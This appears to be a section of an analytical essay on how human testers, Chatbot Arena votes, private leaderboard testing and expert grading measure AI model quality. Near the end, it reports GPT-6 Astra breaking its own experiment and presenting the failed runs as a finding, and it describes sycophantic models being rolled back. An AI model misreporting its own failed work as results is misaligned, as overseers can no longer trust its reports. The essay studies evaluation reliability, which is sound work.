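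The testers' unease proved justified, but one case isn't enough to judge how much weight such impressions deserve. Testers may also dislike a change of style that does users no harm. To judge their reliability, a developer would have to record their objections before every release and compare them with what happened afterwards, including for releases that caused no trouble.

### Human testing in release decisions

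After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch. It would do so on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B results looked good. It also planned to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let some users volunteer to try certain updates before launch;
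- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests; and
- explain the known limitations of even small updates.

These changes address the company's mistake in April, when it launched even though testers had noticed something wrong. The power to block a launch therefore matters most. The volunteer phase may reveal problems that short trials miss, but people who volunteer for early versions may be unusually enthusiastic about them.

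Developers still cite testers' impressions in 2026. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from Anthropic's announcement of its November models in which the company reports that testers found them clearer communicators than earlier versions. This finding doesn't show whether unfavourable impressions could have stopped the release.

### How public votes become a target

Chatbot Arena's scores come from blind votes that any visitor to the site can cast. According to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, the ranking became so influential that billions of dollars of investment were being evaluated based on its scores. Developers therefore had a strong reason to raise their models' scores.

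A company can raise its model's ranking by making the model more useful, which is what the ranking is supposed to encourage. It can also choose whichever version voters like best, train on the kinds of prompts they write, or adopt a style that wins votes. Even if every vote is honest, the score becomes a worse guide to the model's quality when the company's choices improve the score more than they improve the model. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the measure coming from voters instead of a reward model.

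The best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta tuned an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick for a leaderboard based on human votes and released a different version. According to Surge AI, which sells human data labelling, when someone asked the experimental version the time, it replied with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis, and avoided answering the question. High votes for the experimental version are little evidence of the released version's quality, even if voters did enjoy the style.

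Surge AI also examined 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, the winning response wrongly reported what Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. If all 500 votes named a winner, picking winners at random would have produced about as much disagreement. The figure doesn't establish that half the votes were wrong, because the company has a commercial interest in showing that unpaid public votes are unreliable, and its reviewers may have valued accuracy over the qualities that voters cared about.

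### Private tests and selective reporting

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data from two million Arena comparisons covering 243 models. They found that some companies tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for images.

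Publishing the best of several scores introduces a bias, because the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. It resembles best-of-n sampling, except that the developer selects a whole model instead of one response. Suppose that the versions' true scores with voters have a standard deviation of $\sigma_T$, and that the limited number of votes adds random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma_E$. If both follow normal distributions, the best observed score exceeds the average version's true score by

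$$c_N\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

on average, where $c_N$ grows with the number of versions, $N$. It is about 0.56 for two versions and 2.0 for 27. The share of the lead that reflects a real preference among voters is $\sigma_T^2/(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2)$, the same ratio that describes how much of a noisy reward score reflects true quality.

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the errors one of 6, the highest-scoring of 27 versions will lead the average by about 32 points. About 28 of those points reflect what voters like, and the other 4 are luck. New votes will remove the luck, but they won't show whether the 28 points came from better answers or more attractive formatting.

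Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point difference between the identical copies is well within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would still benefit from chance. The 38-point difference between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance. However, the published margins imply a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 72 points, so the voters' preference could be anything from trivial to large.

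The paper's estimates of the benefit from private testing are less consistent. Its summary of the simulations gives an increase of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the text gives about 50 points from testing 20. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

### Training on the Arena's prompts

Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. More data could help a company build a model for the site's users.

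To test this, the researchers fine-tuned models with a fixed training budget and varied the share of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge, so this experiment doesn't show that human voters would prefer the resulting models by the same margin. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena, but that correlation was measured across existing models and may not hold for one trained on this kind of data. The experiment is good evidence that developers can tune a model to the Arena's prompts, but weaker evidence of how much this tuning would improve the model's results in human votes.

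### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operators, LMArena (now Arena), disputed much of the criticism. They said that any developer could test multiple versions if capacity allowed, and that larger companies submitted more versions because they developed more. Their testing policy had been public since March 2024, and they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025.

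Arena's operators estimated that selection bias would add about 11 points to a score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain would shrink as new votes came in. The estimate is plausible for the part of the gain due to luck, since the random error in a score with 3,000 votes is around 6 points and the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14. The operators also objected that the original simulation had used an arbitrary spread of scores, which largely determined its result.

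They argued that any substantial increase in score had to come from a real improvement in the model, and that a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best version. They are right if "best" means the version voters prefer, but this doesn't show that the preferred version is more accurate or more useful for work that voters can't check in a few minutes.

Arena promised to label a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel before the release. It also promised to mark retired models more clearly. Singh and colleagues wanted stricter rules, including a requirement to publish every tested model's score permanently and a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time. New votes would correct for luck, and publishing every score would also show readers how much selection had taken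 place.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive responses are to typical users on typical queries. This claim goes beyond the evidence from private testing, since voters can recognise many good answers and obvious mistakes. Public votes are most informative when researchers report every model they test, as in the experiment with nine reward models, but even then the votes measure what visitors prefer.

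### A benchmark index and expert grading in 2026

Experts may also reject the work of a model that scores well on automated tests. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A difference between this index and human grading shows how much a model's apparent quality can depend on the measure, but it is not evidence of reward overoptimisation, because the index is not a training reward.

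Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. The score is the share of rubric items a model's work satisfied, based on the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. A model that scores 65% may have met the easier criteria and failed the ones that matter most, so it is not necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

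Someone who knows the work can see why that conclusion is wrong, but a grader checking only for a clear finding might give it credit. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate practical ability partly because they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and partly because developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. Their models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement.

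According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. However, these two leading models of that round had the same average score when graded on Epoch's own tasks.

That tie doesn't show that the two models are equally good, because the round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points, and a tie would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 15 points either way. The result also depends on which tasks are chosen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering.

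Expert grading against a fixed standard also shows whether a model's work is good enough to use. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people compare AI work on freelance projects with work by paid professionals. Claude Fable 5, which predates the models in Epoch's tests, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. A vote between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 could have picked out the better model without showing that both usually fell short of what a client would accept.
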